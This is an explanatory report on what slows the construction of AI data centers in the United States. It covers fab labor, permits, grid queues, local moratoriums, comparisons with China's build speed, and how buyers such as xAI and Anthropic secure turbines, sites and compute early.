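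The first fab started volume production at the end of 2024, so the shortage delayed it less than Liu had feared. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the project still took at least twice as long as a fab in Taiwan (South China Morning Post's *TSMC’s US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*). The engineering company Exyte gives a similar ratio for the whole industry, 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. It blames slow permits and the fact that American crews don't build around the clock (Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*), so a shortage of skills explains only part of the difference.

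Regulation took time because Arizona had few rules for a plant like this. Wei said TSMC paid experts to work out the rules with local officials, and they ended up with 18,000 at a cost of $35 million. That is about 0.05% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend on its first three Arizona fabs. The company could easily pay for the work, but it still had to wait for the rules to be written.

Later fabs benefit from this work and from crews who have already built one. By May 2026 the Arizona operation was ahead of expectations, but TSMC still listed labor, visas, regulation and water among its difficulties (TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026)). More than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan were nearing the end of three-year postings.

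A shortage of workers doesn't seem to have determined how soon the second fab could open. TSMC said in April 2025 that construction was complete, and the City of Phoenix later said the same, but TSMC scheduled machine installation to start only in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). However, "complete" may have meant only the outer building, in which case crews were still fitting out the clean rooms for part of the time before installation.

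TSMC broke ground on a fifth phase in Arizona on December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). With that much construction ahead, TSMC can offer an electrician years of work in one place, which a newcomer with a single project can't.

### Zoning, air permits and federal reviews

A developer first needs land where local rules allow a data center. Some zoning permits one "by right", which means officials must approve a plan that meets the written rules. Elsewhere, the developer has to ask elected officials to rezone the land. This involves public notices, hearings and a vote, and the officials can refuse.

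The site then needs an air permit. A data center on the grid needs one mainly for its backup diesel generators, which run a few hours a month. A large gas plant needs a stricter permit, and its owner has to model how the exhaust will spread and show that the plant will use the best available pollution controls. The Clean Air Act gives regulators one year to decide after they receive a complete application, but preparing the application adds months.

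A builder generally can't start on a major source of air pollution without an air permit. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025, earlier than planned, after getting its air permit and talking to the federal government about faster approval (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025)). In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency announced guidance that lets builders start on some parts of a site that emit nothing, and said a formal rule would follow. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center before it had a permit for them.

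Federal environmental review applies only if a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to let a project use federal land or fill in protected wetlands. Many data centers on private land never need a review. A gas plant that needs a new interstate pipeline may depend on the pipeline's review. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that half of the full reviews finished between 2010 and 2018 took more than three and a half years. By 2024 the median was a little over two years.

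Congress set a two-year limit for full federal environmental reviews in 2023. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review must cover, which makes it harder for opponents to overturn one. An executive order that July directed agencies to exempt more data center projects from review and speed up others. These changes help projects on federal land most, and none of them overrides county zoning.

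| Step | Data center on the grid | Large gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | A few months by right, 6–18 months if rezoning | 6–18 months |
| Air permit | 3–9 months | 12–18 months |
| Full federal review | Usually none | About 2 years if required |
| Grid connection | One to several years | Over 3 years to an agreement |

The ranges for zoning, air permits and connecting a data center are rough estimates. These steps overlap, so adding their times would overstate the total.

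### Connecting to the grid

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study whether its electricity would overload any lines or equipment. If it would, the developer may have to pay for upgrades. Operators often study plants in groups, so when one developer withdraws, the cost for the others changes and the operator may have to repeat part of the study.

The typical wait from connection request to operation rose from 22 months for plants that started operating in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). The American Public Power Association reported that the next edition, from July 2026, put the median time to a signed connection agreement at well over three years and the time to operation at more than five.

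Waits for grid connection probably peaked in 2025. Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Most of the plants in these figures applied around 2020 to 2022. A developer applying now faces new rules and a shorter queue and may wait less, but nobody can measure that until the plants are running. The waits include construction and any delay by the developer, so the grid operator isn't responsible for all of that time.

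Most requests never lead to a power plant. Of the capacity that entered American queues between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The median project withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those withdrawn in 2025. Earlier withdrawals help the projects behind them, because operators spend less time studying plants that nobody will build.

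The queue is shrinking overall, but requests from gas plants grew 23% in the first half of 2026, to 305 GW. At 60 to 70 GW a year, the world's turbine factories would need more than four years to supply all these plants, even if no other country bought turbines. Many of the plants would therefore still have to wait for turbines if grid operators approved every request immediately.

A data center that draws power from the grid goes through a separate process with its utility, and there are no equally good national figures for how long that takes. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect data centers and other large users. FERC asked them to develop efficient studies, options for customers who can reduce their demand at busy times, and rules for sites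 with their own generators. The orders did not change any connection rules by themselves, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

In October, FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM had wanted to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation, but FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to approve the proposal. Even if it does, the utility would still have to build any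 new lines and substations after the review.

FERC approved a plan by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, to speed up its older grid-connection studies. Those studies cover about 125 GW of generation and storage (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

Texas mostly runs its own grid outside FERC's control. In September its regulator dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee for large users and gave them longer to meet deadlines (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). This makes connecting cheaper for serious developers, but it also encourages speculative requests, as a low deposit on a turbine does.

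### How much does local opposition block?

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, sells its reports to people who worry about this risk, so it has some reason to count generously. The total combines blocked projects with ones delayed by only a few months and uses each project's announced value, so it doesn't measure how much computing power opposition has prevented.

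Votes are stronger evidence of public feeling. In 2026, as of November 4, Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centers, and 46 of the results favored tighter control (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Such measures mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the country as a whole is probably less one-sided, but a developer has to win over the people who live near the site.

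Temporary bans on new data centers also spread in 2026. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton (2026), *Coming to a county near you*). In a single week in September, eight more places approved temporary bans and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent one, according to a newsletter by Urbano (2026), *Data Centers*. Some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project (Data Center Watch (2026), *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

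New York introduced the first statewide moratorium in July. It pauses permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write new rules (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). At least 15 other states have considered a moratorium, but proposals failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, and Maine's governor vetoed one that would have covered sites above 20 megawatts.

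A moratorium's end date isn't very reliable. Baltimore County extended its pause by a year in September 2026 (Bansil 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*), and in November Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own through June 2027. Moratoriums usually affect only projects without permits, so they make permitted sites more valuable and protect their owners from new competitors.

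Local opposition may well matter less than the headlines suggest, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and a developer needs approval from only one. Some counties want the tax revenue. But a large site also needs a strong transmission line, and often a gas pipeline, water and workers, which rules out many counties. Opposition causes the most delay when it spreads to the limited number of places that have these things.

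### Payments, lawsuits and moving elsewhere

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a small farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center of more than 1 GW. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days. The township, which would have had to pay for a long court case out of a very small budget, settled in October and let the project go ahead. The developer agreed to pay about $14 million toward farmland preservation, fire services and other local needs. A delay of less than a day would defer that much revenue at a 1 GW site, at Accenture's rate of more than $1 billion a year for each 100 MW.

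Lawsuits can also overturn a project's approval. In December 2023, Prince William County in Virginia approved rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centers beside a Civil War battlefield. Residents sued, and in August 2025, 20 months after the approval, a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. The developers had ample money but couldn't use it to fix the county's mistake. By September 2026, the county was also moving to end by-right building of data centers, Urbano reports.

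The Michigan settlement shows that money can be very effective against a small local government with weak legal grounds for refusing a project. It is less useful when residents can sue or put the project to a vote. A company can offer lower taxes or a new fire station, but it can't legally buy votes, and people who object to noise or rising electricity bills may refuse any offer. A large offer might even convince them that the project is worse than they thought.

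When a project meets local opposition, moving to another site is often simpler. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a proposed data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. The main drawback of moving is delay, because a grid connection request is tied to a particular location. A developer who leaves in the third year of a four-year wait usually has to start again.

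A very large project is also more likely to meet resistance. It needs more power, water, land and new transmission lines, so it affects more people. Some laws also apply only above a certain size. A buyer could avoid New York's 50-megawatt limit by building 1 GW as 21 sites of just under 50 megawatts each, but it would then need 21 sets of permits and 21 grid connections, and officials would probably notice that it was avoiding the limit.

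### Which waits overlap with equipment orders?

Some buyers reserve a turbine before choosing a site. If GE Vernova delivers the turbine in 2031, a buyer that starts early enough can get the zoning, air permit and grid agreement before then, so none of them delays the plant. Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years, which doesn't leave enough time because the grid agreement alone takes longer.

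Other steps have to happen in order. A grid operator won't study a plant without a location, and usually requires proof that the developer controls the land. Builders need zoning approval and, for a major source of pollution, at least part of the air permit before they can begin. Most construction workers start after that. A data center with on-site power can open without waiting for the grid, but it needs the stricter air permit required for a power plant.

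A local delay matters more when the equipment arrives early. Suppose a buyer applies for rezoning and a grid connection on the same day, and each takes a year. Construction takes 1.5 years and can't start until the rezoning is approved. A transformer takes 2.5 years to arrive. Once the building and the transformer are both ready, crews need half a year to install and test everything. The table shows when the site opens, with and without a one-year moratorium that delays the rezoning.

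| When the buyer orders the transformer | No moratorium | One-year moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| After the grid review | 4 years | 4 years |
| On the first day | 3 years | 4 years |

The moratorium doesn't delay the slower buyer, because its building would have sat idle until the transformer arrived anyway. The buyer who ordered on the first day loses the year it had gained, and may also need a different transformer after the grid review.

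## What does China's speed of construction show?

China added 543 GW of power capacity in 2025, roughly twelve times as much as the United States. Its record suggests that rules and institutions, rather than engineering, cause most of the American delay before construction starts. Once builders are on site, a coal plant still takes about two years and a nuclear reactor about five. But China still can't make nearly as many advanced chips as it wants, despite having had the money and the political will for over a decade.

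### How much power China adds

The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy regulator. China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). It also added about 93 GW of coal and gas capacity, 75% more than in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The American figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration and are rounded.

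| Gigawatts added | China, 2025 | China, January to September 2026 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 111 | 27 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | Up to 70 | 5 |
| All sources except batteries | 543 | 250 | 38 |

The American column also leaves out rooftop solar panels, which would add about 5 GW.

A gigawatt of solar or wind yields much less energy than a gigawatt of coal, because panels produce nothing at night and wind varies. In 2025 solar and wind made up 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Each gigawatt of solar and wind therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of the country's other capacity. Adjusting for this narrows China's lead only a little, to perhaps ten times, because most of the capacity the United States added was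 also solar and wind.

The coal and gas figure matters more for a data center that runs all night. China was able to add more of this capacity in one year than the world's gas turbine factories can make because most of it burns coal. A coal plant boils water to drive a steam turbine, whose blades stay far below their melting point and so don't have to be single crystals. Several Chinese companies make all the main parts.

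China's electricity use rose by 5% in 2025 to 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, more than twice the American total, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That increase equals 57 GW running continuously. Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026) reported that the NEA expects computing to need at least 100 billion more kilowatt-hours each year until 2030, or about 11 GW. So in 2025 China's power system met about five times the yearly growth that the NEA expects from computing.

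Growth in China's generating capacity slowed in 2026. The country added 54% less solar in the first nine months than a year earlier (*China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound*, 2026). In April, the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expected more than 400 GW of new capacity from all sources for the year (青山, *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦*, 2026). By October it expected a little over 350 GW (每日经济新闻, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*, 2026).

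The fall in solar came from a change in pricing rules, not a physical limit. China's panel factories could make more than before, and its crews had just installed a record amount. Since June 2025, new solar farms have had to sell their electricity at market prices instead of getting a guaranteed price for much of it. Developers rushed to finish before the change, then held back. Patel (2026) reports in *Chart* that solar additions in April 2026 were 10 GW, 79% below those of April 2025, and that analysts had expected the slowdown.

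### Build times for similar projects

The times below run from the start of construction to the start of operation, or to the first deliveries for the car factories.

| Project | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large coal unit | About 2–2.5 years | 4.7 years (Prairie State, Illinois, 2012) |
| First AP1000 reactor | 9.4 years (Sanmen 1, 2018) | 10.4 years (Vogtle 3, 2023) |
| Reactor of a familiar design | 5.2 years (Zhangzhou 1, 2025) | None recent |
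| Long direct-current power line | About 2 years (Shaanxi–Anhui, 2026) | 2.5–3 years (SunZia, due 2026) |
| Tesla car factory | Just under 1 year (Shanghai, 2019) | About 1.7 years (Texas, 2022) |

The power lines most clearly separate delays before construction from delays during it. China's line from Shaanxi to Anhui is about 1,000 kilometers long and is an ultra-high-voltage line, meaning it runs at 800,000 volts or more so that little energy is lost on the way. SunZia, which runs from New Mexico to Arizona, is slightly shorter and carries less than half as much power. The two lines took a similar time to build, but SunZia's developers first proposed it in 2006 and started construction only in 2023, after 17 years of route changes, permits and lawsuits. Building as fast as the Chinese would have saved them less than a year, while starting construction two years after the proposal would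 have saved 15 years.

China had 25 of these direct-current lines in service by September 2026, with a combined capacity of over 340 GW.

The reactors suggest that China's government explains only part of the country's construction speed. Sanmen 1 and Vogtle 3 share a design, the American AP1000. Sanmen 1 had a determined state behind it, with quick approvals, cheap loans and plenty of workers, but it still took more than nine years because the design was unfinished when work began and the main coolant pumps needed fixing. Zhangzhou 1 took just over five years. Its design, the Hualong One, was developed from reactors that Chinese crews had been building for decades.

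### Why is China faster?

The usual explanation for China's speed is quick approval and access to land. The Chinese state owns all urban land and can take over village land for public projects, paying compensation that it largely sets itself. A power line in the national plan has the support of every province on its route, at least officially. China's 2026–2030 power system plan also requires electricity supply to come before the demand it will serve. An American utility that builds early has to convince a regulator that its customers should pay for equipment that isn't needed yet.

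State finance is the second possible reason for China's speed. The rating agency China Chengxin (2026) bases its stable outlook for power producers partly on their easy access to funding. China invested 639.5 billion yuan in its grid in 2025, and its main power companies invested 1.09 trillion yuan in generation, about $240 billion in total, according to 联合资信's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested well over $300 billion in the same year, so a lack of money can't be slowing American data centers down. Cheap finance probably matters more for projects that no private company would pay for, such as a power line to a desert where the solar farms haven't been built yet.

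Standard designs explain much of the difference between Sanmen and Zhangzhou. A crew that has just finished one reactor moves to the next with the same drawings, and the valve maker already has the molds. Georgia's utility had no crew like this for Vogtle, because American builders had started almost no reactors since the 1970s.

Spare factory capacity matters most for solar. China can make about twice as many panels a year as the world installs, so a developer there can get panels within weeks. Its boiler and steam turbine makers are also used to far larger orders than US makers are. Labor helps too, since China has tens of millions of construction workers, many of whom live on site and move between provinces, and crews often work around the clock.

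Comparing two countries can't show how much each of these causes contributes, because China has all of them at once and they reinforce each other. Fast approvals keep orders coming, steady orders keep factories and crews busy, and busy crews make the next approval less risky. Tesla's Shanghai and Texas factories had the same owner and similar products, but comparing them doesn't isolate one cause either. The Texas factory was built during the pandemic, and in Shanghai officials acted faster and suppliers were nearer.

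Japan and Taiwan provide some evidence that a country doesn't need weak rights of objection to build quickly, provided that its builders are in practice and the site is ready. Both are democracies with independent courts. Japan built the reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in four years in the 1990s, and a chip factory takes half as long to build in Taiwan as in the United States. But Japan was slow to get sites ready, because governments and utilities there often spent a decade or more winning over a town.

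### What the speed costs

China's power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is a third of the hours in those months. Part of the drop comes from the growing share of solar, which can't run at night. But coal plants were also idle more often, and China kept opening new ones. At an October press conference, the NEA (2026) said coal generation fell by 4.0% in July, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September.

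Demand had also slowed. Electricity use grew by 3.9% in the first nine months while capacity grew by 11.2%, as Yicai's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026) reported. A private American power company that built this far ahead of its customers could go bankrupt, as several did after the boom of 2000. This overbuilding is wasteful, but it helps anyone opening a data center because the spare plants already exist. Supply was ample even in July and August, when China's monthly electricity use reached record levels of over a trillion kilowatt-hours.

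Debt is harder to see in the power figures. China's state railway company, which built the world's largest high-speed rail network in the same way, owes about 6 trillion yuan. Local governments borrowed heavily for roads and industrial parks that earn too little to repay the loans. Solar panel makers have lost billions of dollars since 2024 because they built too many factories.

Fast construction also harms people who live where projects are built. The Three Gorges Dam displaced more than a million people, and few had any real chance to stop it. Objections sometimes succeed, more often through protest than through the courts. In 2016 the city of Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel plant after several days of demonstrations.

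### Plenty of power, too few chips

China has tried to expand chipmaking with the same methods. Since 2014 its national chip fund has raised over 680 billion yuan, about $95 billion, in three rounds. Factories in China bought around $50 billion of chipmaking machines in 2024, more than factories in any other country. They now make hundreds of billions of chips a year, but most are simple ones for cars, appliances and chargers.

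ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, won't license the export. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, therefore prints its finest patterns with immersion machines, splitting one layer into several exposures. Suppose a chip needs 20 EUV passes, and SMIC needs three immersion passes to replace each one. If every pass ruins 1% of the chips, 82% survive the 20 passes (0.99²⁰) but only 55% survive the 60 (0.99⁶⁰). The extra passes also tie up machines that could be printing other wafers.

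Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Huawei sells these chips in systems of 384 that each draw around 560 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would use about 0.9 GW before cooling. In 2025 China added that much generating capacity every 15 hours, although most of it was solar and wind.

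Cheap electricity makes up for part of the gap. Huawei's system uses more than twice as much power per calculation as the Nvidia system it competed with in 2025, but Chinese operators can afford the extra electricity. Spare power can't make up for a shortage of chips, so Chinese companies also buy, rent or smuggle foreign ones. High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, besides EUV. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, when Chinese memory makers were years behind SK Hynix.

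China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to mass production. The Shenzhen team should be faster because it knows the method works and includes people who have done it before, but it also has to find a substitute for the mirrors Zeiss makes for ASML.

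An export ban is also an institutional delay, because the Dutch government could lift it at any time. China would then join the queue for ASML's machines. Gas turbines are better evidence of how long it takes to learn to build advanced machines, because the leading makers have sold turbines to China for decades. Dongfang Electric still spent about 13 years developing the G50, a 50-megawatt turbine that entered service in 2023. The biggest Western and Japanese models are about ten times as powerful.

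### Which waits can a state remove?

A state can remove most of the wait for zoning, permits, land and grid connections if it accepts weaker rights for the people affected and pays for some plants and lines that turn out to be useless. It can do this fairly quickly, since passing a new law takes months.

A country can prevent queues for ordinary equipment only by building the factories before it needs them. China has no long wait for boilers, panels or transformers because it spent 20 years building more factories for them than it needed. A government that started copying this in late 2026 would first have to build the factories and train the crews, and in the meantime its orders would lengthen the existing queues. Ordering ten identical plants instead of ten different ones could shorten construction somewhat, but mainly for the later plants.

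The hardest delay to remove is the wait for something that only a few foreign companies know how to make. China can order a province to approve a power line, but ordering a company to match Zeiss's mirrors wouldn't give it the know-how to do so.

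## Can a rich buyer jump the queue?

A rich buyer can often get a site running months or years earlier than ordinary orders would allow. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a large data center in Memphis in about four months, when one to two years was typical. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rented all of that data center within a month of announcing the deal. But most ways of jumping the queue take chips, slots or sites that someone else would have used. The main exceptions are paying suppliers to expand and rebuilding old machines.

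### Reserving a slot early

On February 9, 2026, the Canadian power producer Maxim Power announced that it had reserved a slot for a 7HA.02, one of GE Vernova's largest gas turbines. Maxim must pay a non-refundable deposit during 2026 and will negotiate the price with GE Vernova later, according to Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030*.

The deposit on a GE Vernova 7HA.02 turbine is probably around $50 million. Wood Mackenzie projects that turbine prices could reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). At that price, a 7HA.02 of about 0.38 GW would cost roughly $230 million. GE Vernova's customers have often put down 20 to 25%, which would be $46 to $58 million.

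Maxim's deposit holds a delivery date but not a price. Siemens Energy aims to turn its reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, partly to benefit from rising prices, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). A customer who reserves early therefore gets a turbine sooner but may still pay the later, higher price.

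Reserving slots early mainly helps buyers who knew years ago what they would need, and someone who became rich in 2026 is too late to have done so in 2024. Two industry consultants estimated that customers held another 30 GW of unreported reservations in 2024, on top of nearly 60 GW of reported orders, according to Power Magazine.

A late buyer can try paying extra. Siemens Energy told investors in June that customers were still willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, especially for data centers, but it didn't say how many months the premium saves. The company can offer an earlier date only if it has a free slot or another customer is willing to wait, so the time saved probably varies a lot between orders.

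### Paying a supplier to expand

A buyer can also fund new capacity by paying cash in advance or by promising to pay for a fixed quantity whether or not it needs it. This moves the risk of a bust from the maker to the buyer. In the earlier example of a factory that costs 100, the maker loses 48 by building now if the boom ends early, which has a 50% chance of happening. A buyer who promises to cover that loss will pay 24 on average. The maker then earns 30 on average by building now, compared with 20 by waiting.

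Cahn described deals like this in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, when Nvidia's H100 was still its main AI chip. Makers of generators, cooling systems and transformers could hardly believe how much the big technology companies wanted to order, and they worried that their factories would end up idle. So the technology companies promised to buy many years of output.

Buyers' advance purchase commitments have become very large. At the end of October 2025, Nvidia had about $50 billion of commitments to buy supplies and reserve production capacity. In January 2026, Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of optical fiber and cable from Corning by 2030, and Corning said it would enlarge a cable factory in North Carolina.

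In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI, whose data centers might eventually need 900,000 memory wafers a month, perhaps 40% of world output when the letters were signed. A letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Even a firm order of that size would at first mostly take memory from other customers, because a new memory factory takes two years or more to build.

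Anthropic has used purchase guarantees to get other companies to build data centers for it. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity, according to InterCapital. It expected nearly 1 GW of that by the end of 2026. By June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The companies that own the buildings and chips can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

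These guarantees are a serious risk for the buyer. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies and must pay much of it no matter how little computing power it uses, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

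A guarantee doesn't ensure delivery either. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on a supplier getting financing, buildings or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A new data center needs chips and turbines from the same factories as every other data center, so guarantees to a cloud company increase total supply only if its suppliers expand too.

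Suppliers have reason to be wary of promises that aren't binding, because a startup that built a factory for one large order would be in trouble if the buyer pulled out. Crusoe, which builds data centers, agreed to buy 29 gas turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a startup that is developing a supersonic airliner and adapting its engine to generate electricity. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that Crusoe pulled out of the deal in September 2026 but said it still planned to use the turbines.

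### Used turbines and second-hand slots

Data center builders are also looking for used turbines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) summarizes the prices for these that Reuters reported on November 9, 2026.

| Condition | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| New | $2–2.5 million |
| Used, in good condition | $1.5–1.7 million |
| Refurbished | About $1.3 million |

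A used turbine costs 15 to 40% less than a new one, even though it is available sooner. It has fewer years left, usually burns more gas for the same electricity and may come without the maker's warranty. The buyer also has to move it and find someone to reinstall it.

The prices are only a rough guide. The new price is more than three times Wood Mackenzie's $600 per kilowatt, so it may include much of the plant around the turbine or apply mainly to small turbines. One buyer recently paid $12.5 million for two used 14.5-megawatt turbines. According to Dan Poole of ReflowX, new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive.

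Rebuilding old machines can add to the total supply of electricity. In April 2026, Crusoe ordered 13 generating sets from ProEnergy, which overhauls the cores of CF6-80C2 jet engines, a type used on large airliners. The sets will produce 650 megawatts in total. ProEnergy planned to deliver them by the summer of 2027, a little over a year after the order. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* that xAI has installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi.

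The supply of old engines and turbines is limited, and their owners know they have become scarce. Ana Amicarella, chief executive of the service company EthosEnergy, said asking prices had risen. Old machines also need permits. Mississippi allows xAI's converted engines to emit more than other generators at the same site, according to Radar Digital's *Retired aircraft engines generate power for AI data centers* (2026), but another state might refuse.

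A buyer might instead take over another customer's slot for a new turbine, if the contract and the manufacturer allow it. Few such deals are public. If the slot's price has not been set, as with Maxim's, the new holder would get an earlier date but no discount. The manufacturer might prefer to take the slot back and resell it.

### Buying a company or a site

In December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect Power for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debts. Intersect was developing several gigawatts of power plants and data center sites, so the deal also included the years of work Intersect had already put into land, permits and grid connections. In November 2026 Google bought a site near Cheyenne, Wyoming, from Crusoe for an undisclosed sum, EconoTimes reports.

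Owners can refuse to sell, even for billions of dollars. In July 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, which had roughly 1.3 GW of power for its data centers. Core Scientific's shareholders, many of whom thought the company was worth more, rejected the offer that October.

A site may also have less power than the buyer needs. In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of a data center that the cloud company Nscale was planning in Loughton, England. The local grid operator had said it couldn't supply enough electricity until the early or mid-2030s.

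Buying a company is less useful for getting chips. A buyer that took over one of TSMC's customers would get its valuable finished designs, but TSMC would still decide how many wafers the new owner received. Even a successful acquisition doesn't increase the total number of grid connections or turbines, but the new owner may use them sooner if the old one was short of money.

### How xAI built a data center in four months

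xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, is the strongest case for speed. Work began on April 24, 2024, when builders added a road to the site of a former Electrolux appliance factory, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which relies partly on satellite images. By September 2 the site had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 131 days, close to the 122 days that Musk announced. Data centers of that size typically take one to two years, Epoch AI estimates.

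| Date | Computing power, in H100 chips | Power for the computers | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | $1.3 billion |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

The old factory already had walls, a roof and a large floor, so xAI could start installing power and cooling almost immediately. Crews worked on many parts of the project at once.

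Musk could also divert chips from his other companies. In June 2024, CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, which had been ahead of them in the queue and now had to wait.

Electricity was the hardest part to get quickly. At first the grid could supply only about 8 megawatts to the site. xAI rented gas turbines, which arrive on trailers and can start running within weeks. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and put their combined capacity at about 420 megawatts.

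xAI had no air permit for the turbines when it started running them. It claimed that temporary use exempted it from federal permits, and civil rights groups protested that the turbines made air pollution in the area worse, CGTN (2026) reports. In June 2025 the civil rights organization NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against it on behalf of local groups.

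xAI had been running turbines for about a year when it got the permit, so the dispute barely delayed the data center, if at all. Meanwhile, people living nearby were exposed to the pollution. Another buyer would be unwise to count on the same treatment. The Environmental Protection Agency says federal pollution standards apply to the turbines and engines that data centers use, and a stricter local regulator could have stopped the machines within days.

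Even xAI couldn't get a permanent power supply much faster than usual. The site's third substation looked complete and connected in satellite images from February 2026, almost 22 months after construction began. The rented turbines let xAI use its chips while it waited for the grid connection.

Building so quickly may also have made the data center less useful. By 2026, SpaceX had bought xAI and was having trouble using Colossus 1 together with two newer data centers more than ten miles away. It blamed an aging network, a mixture of chip generations and delays in sending data between the sites, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

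### Renting from a rival

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1. It would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) confirms the deal and the chip count.

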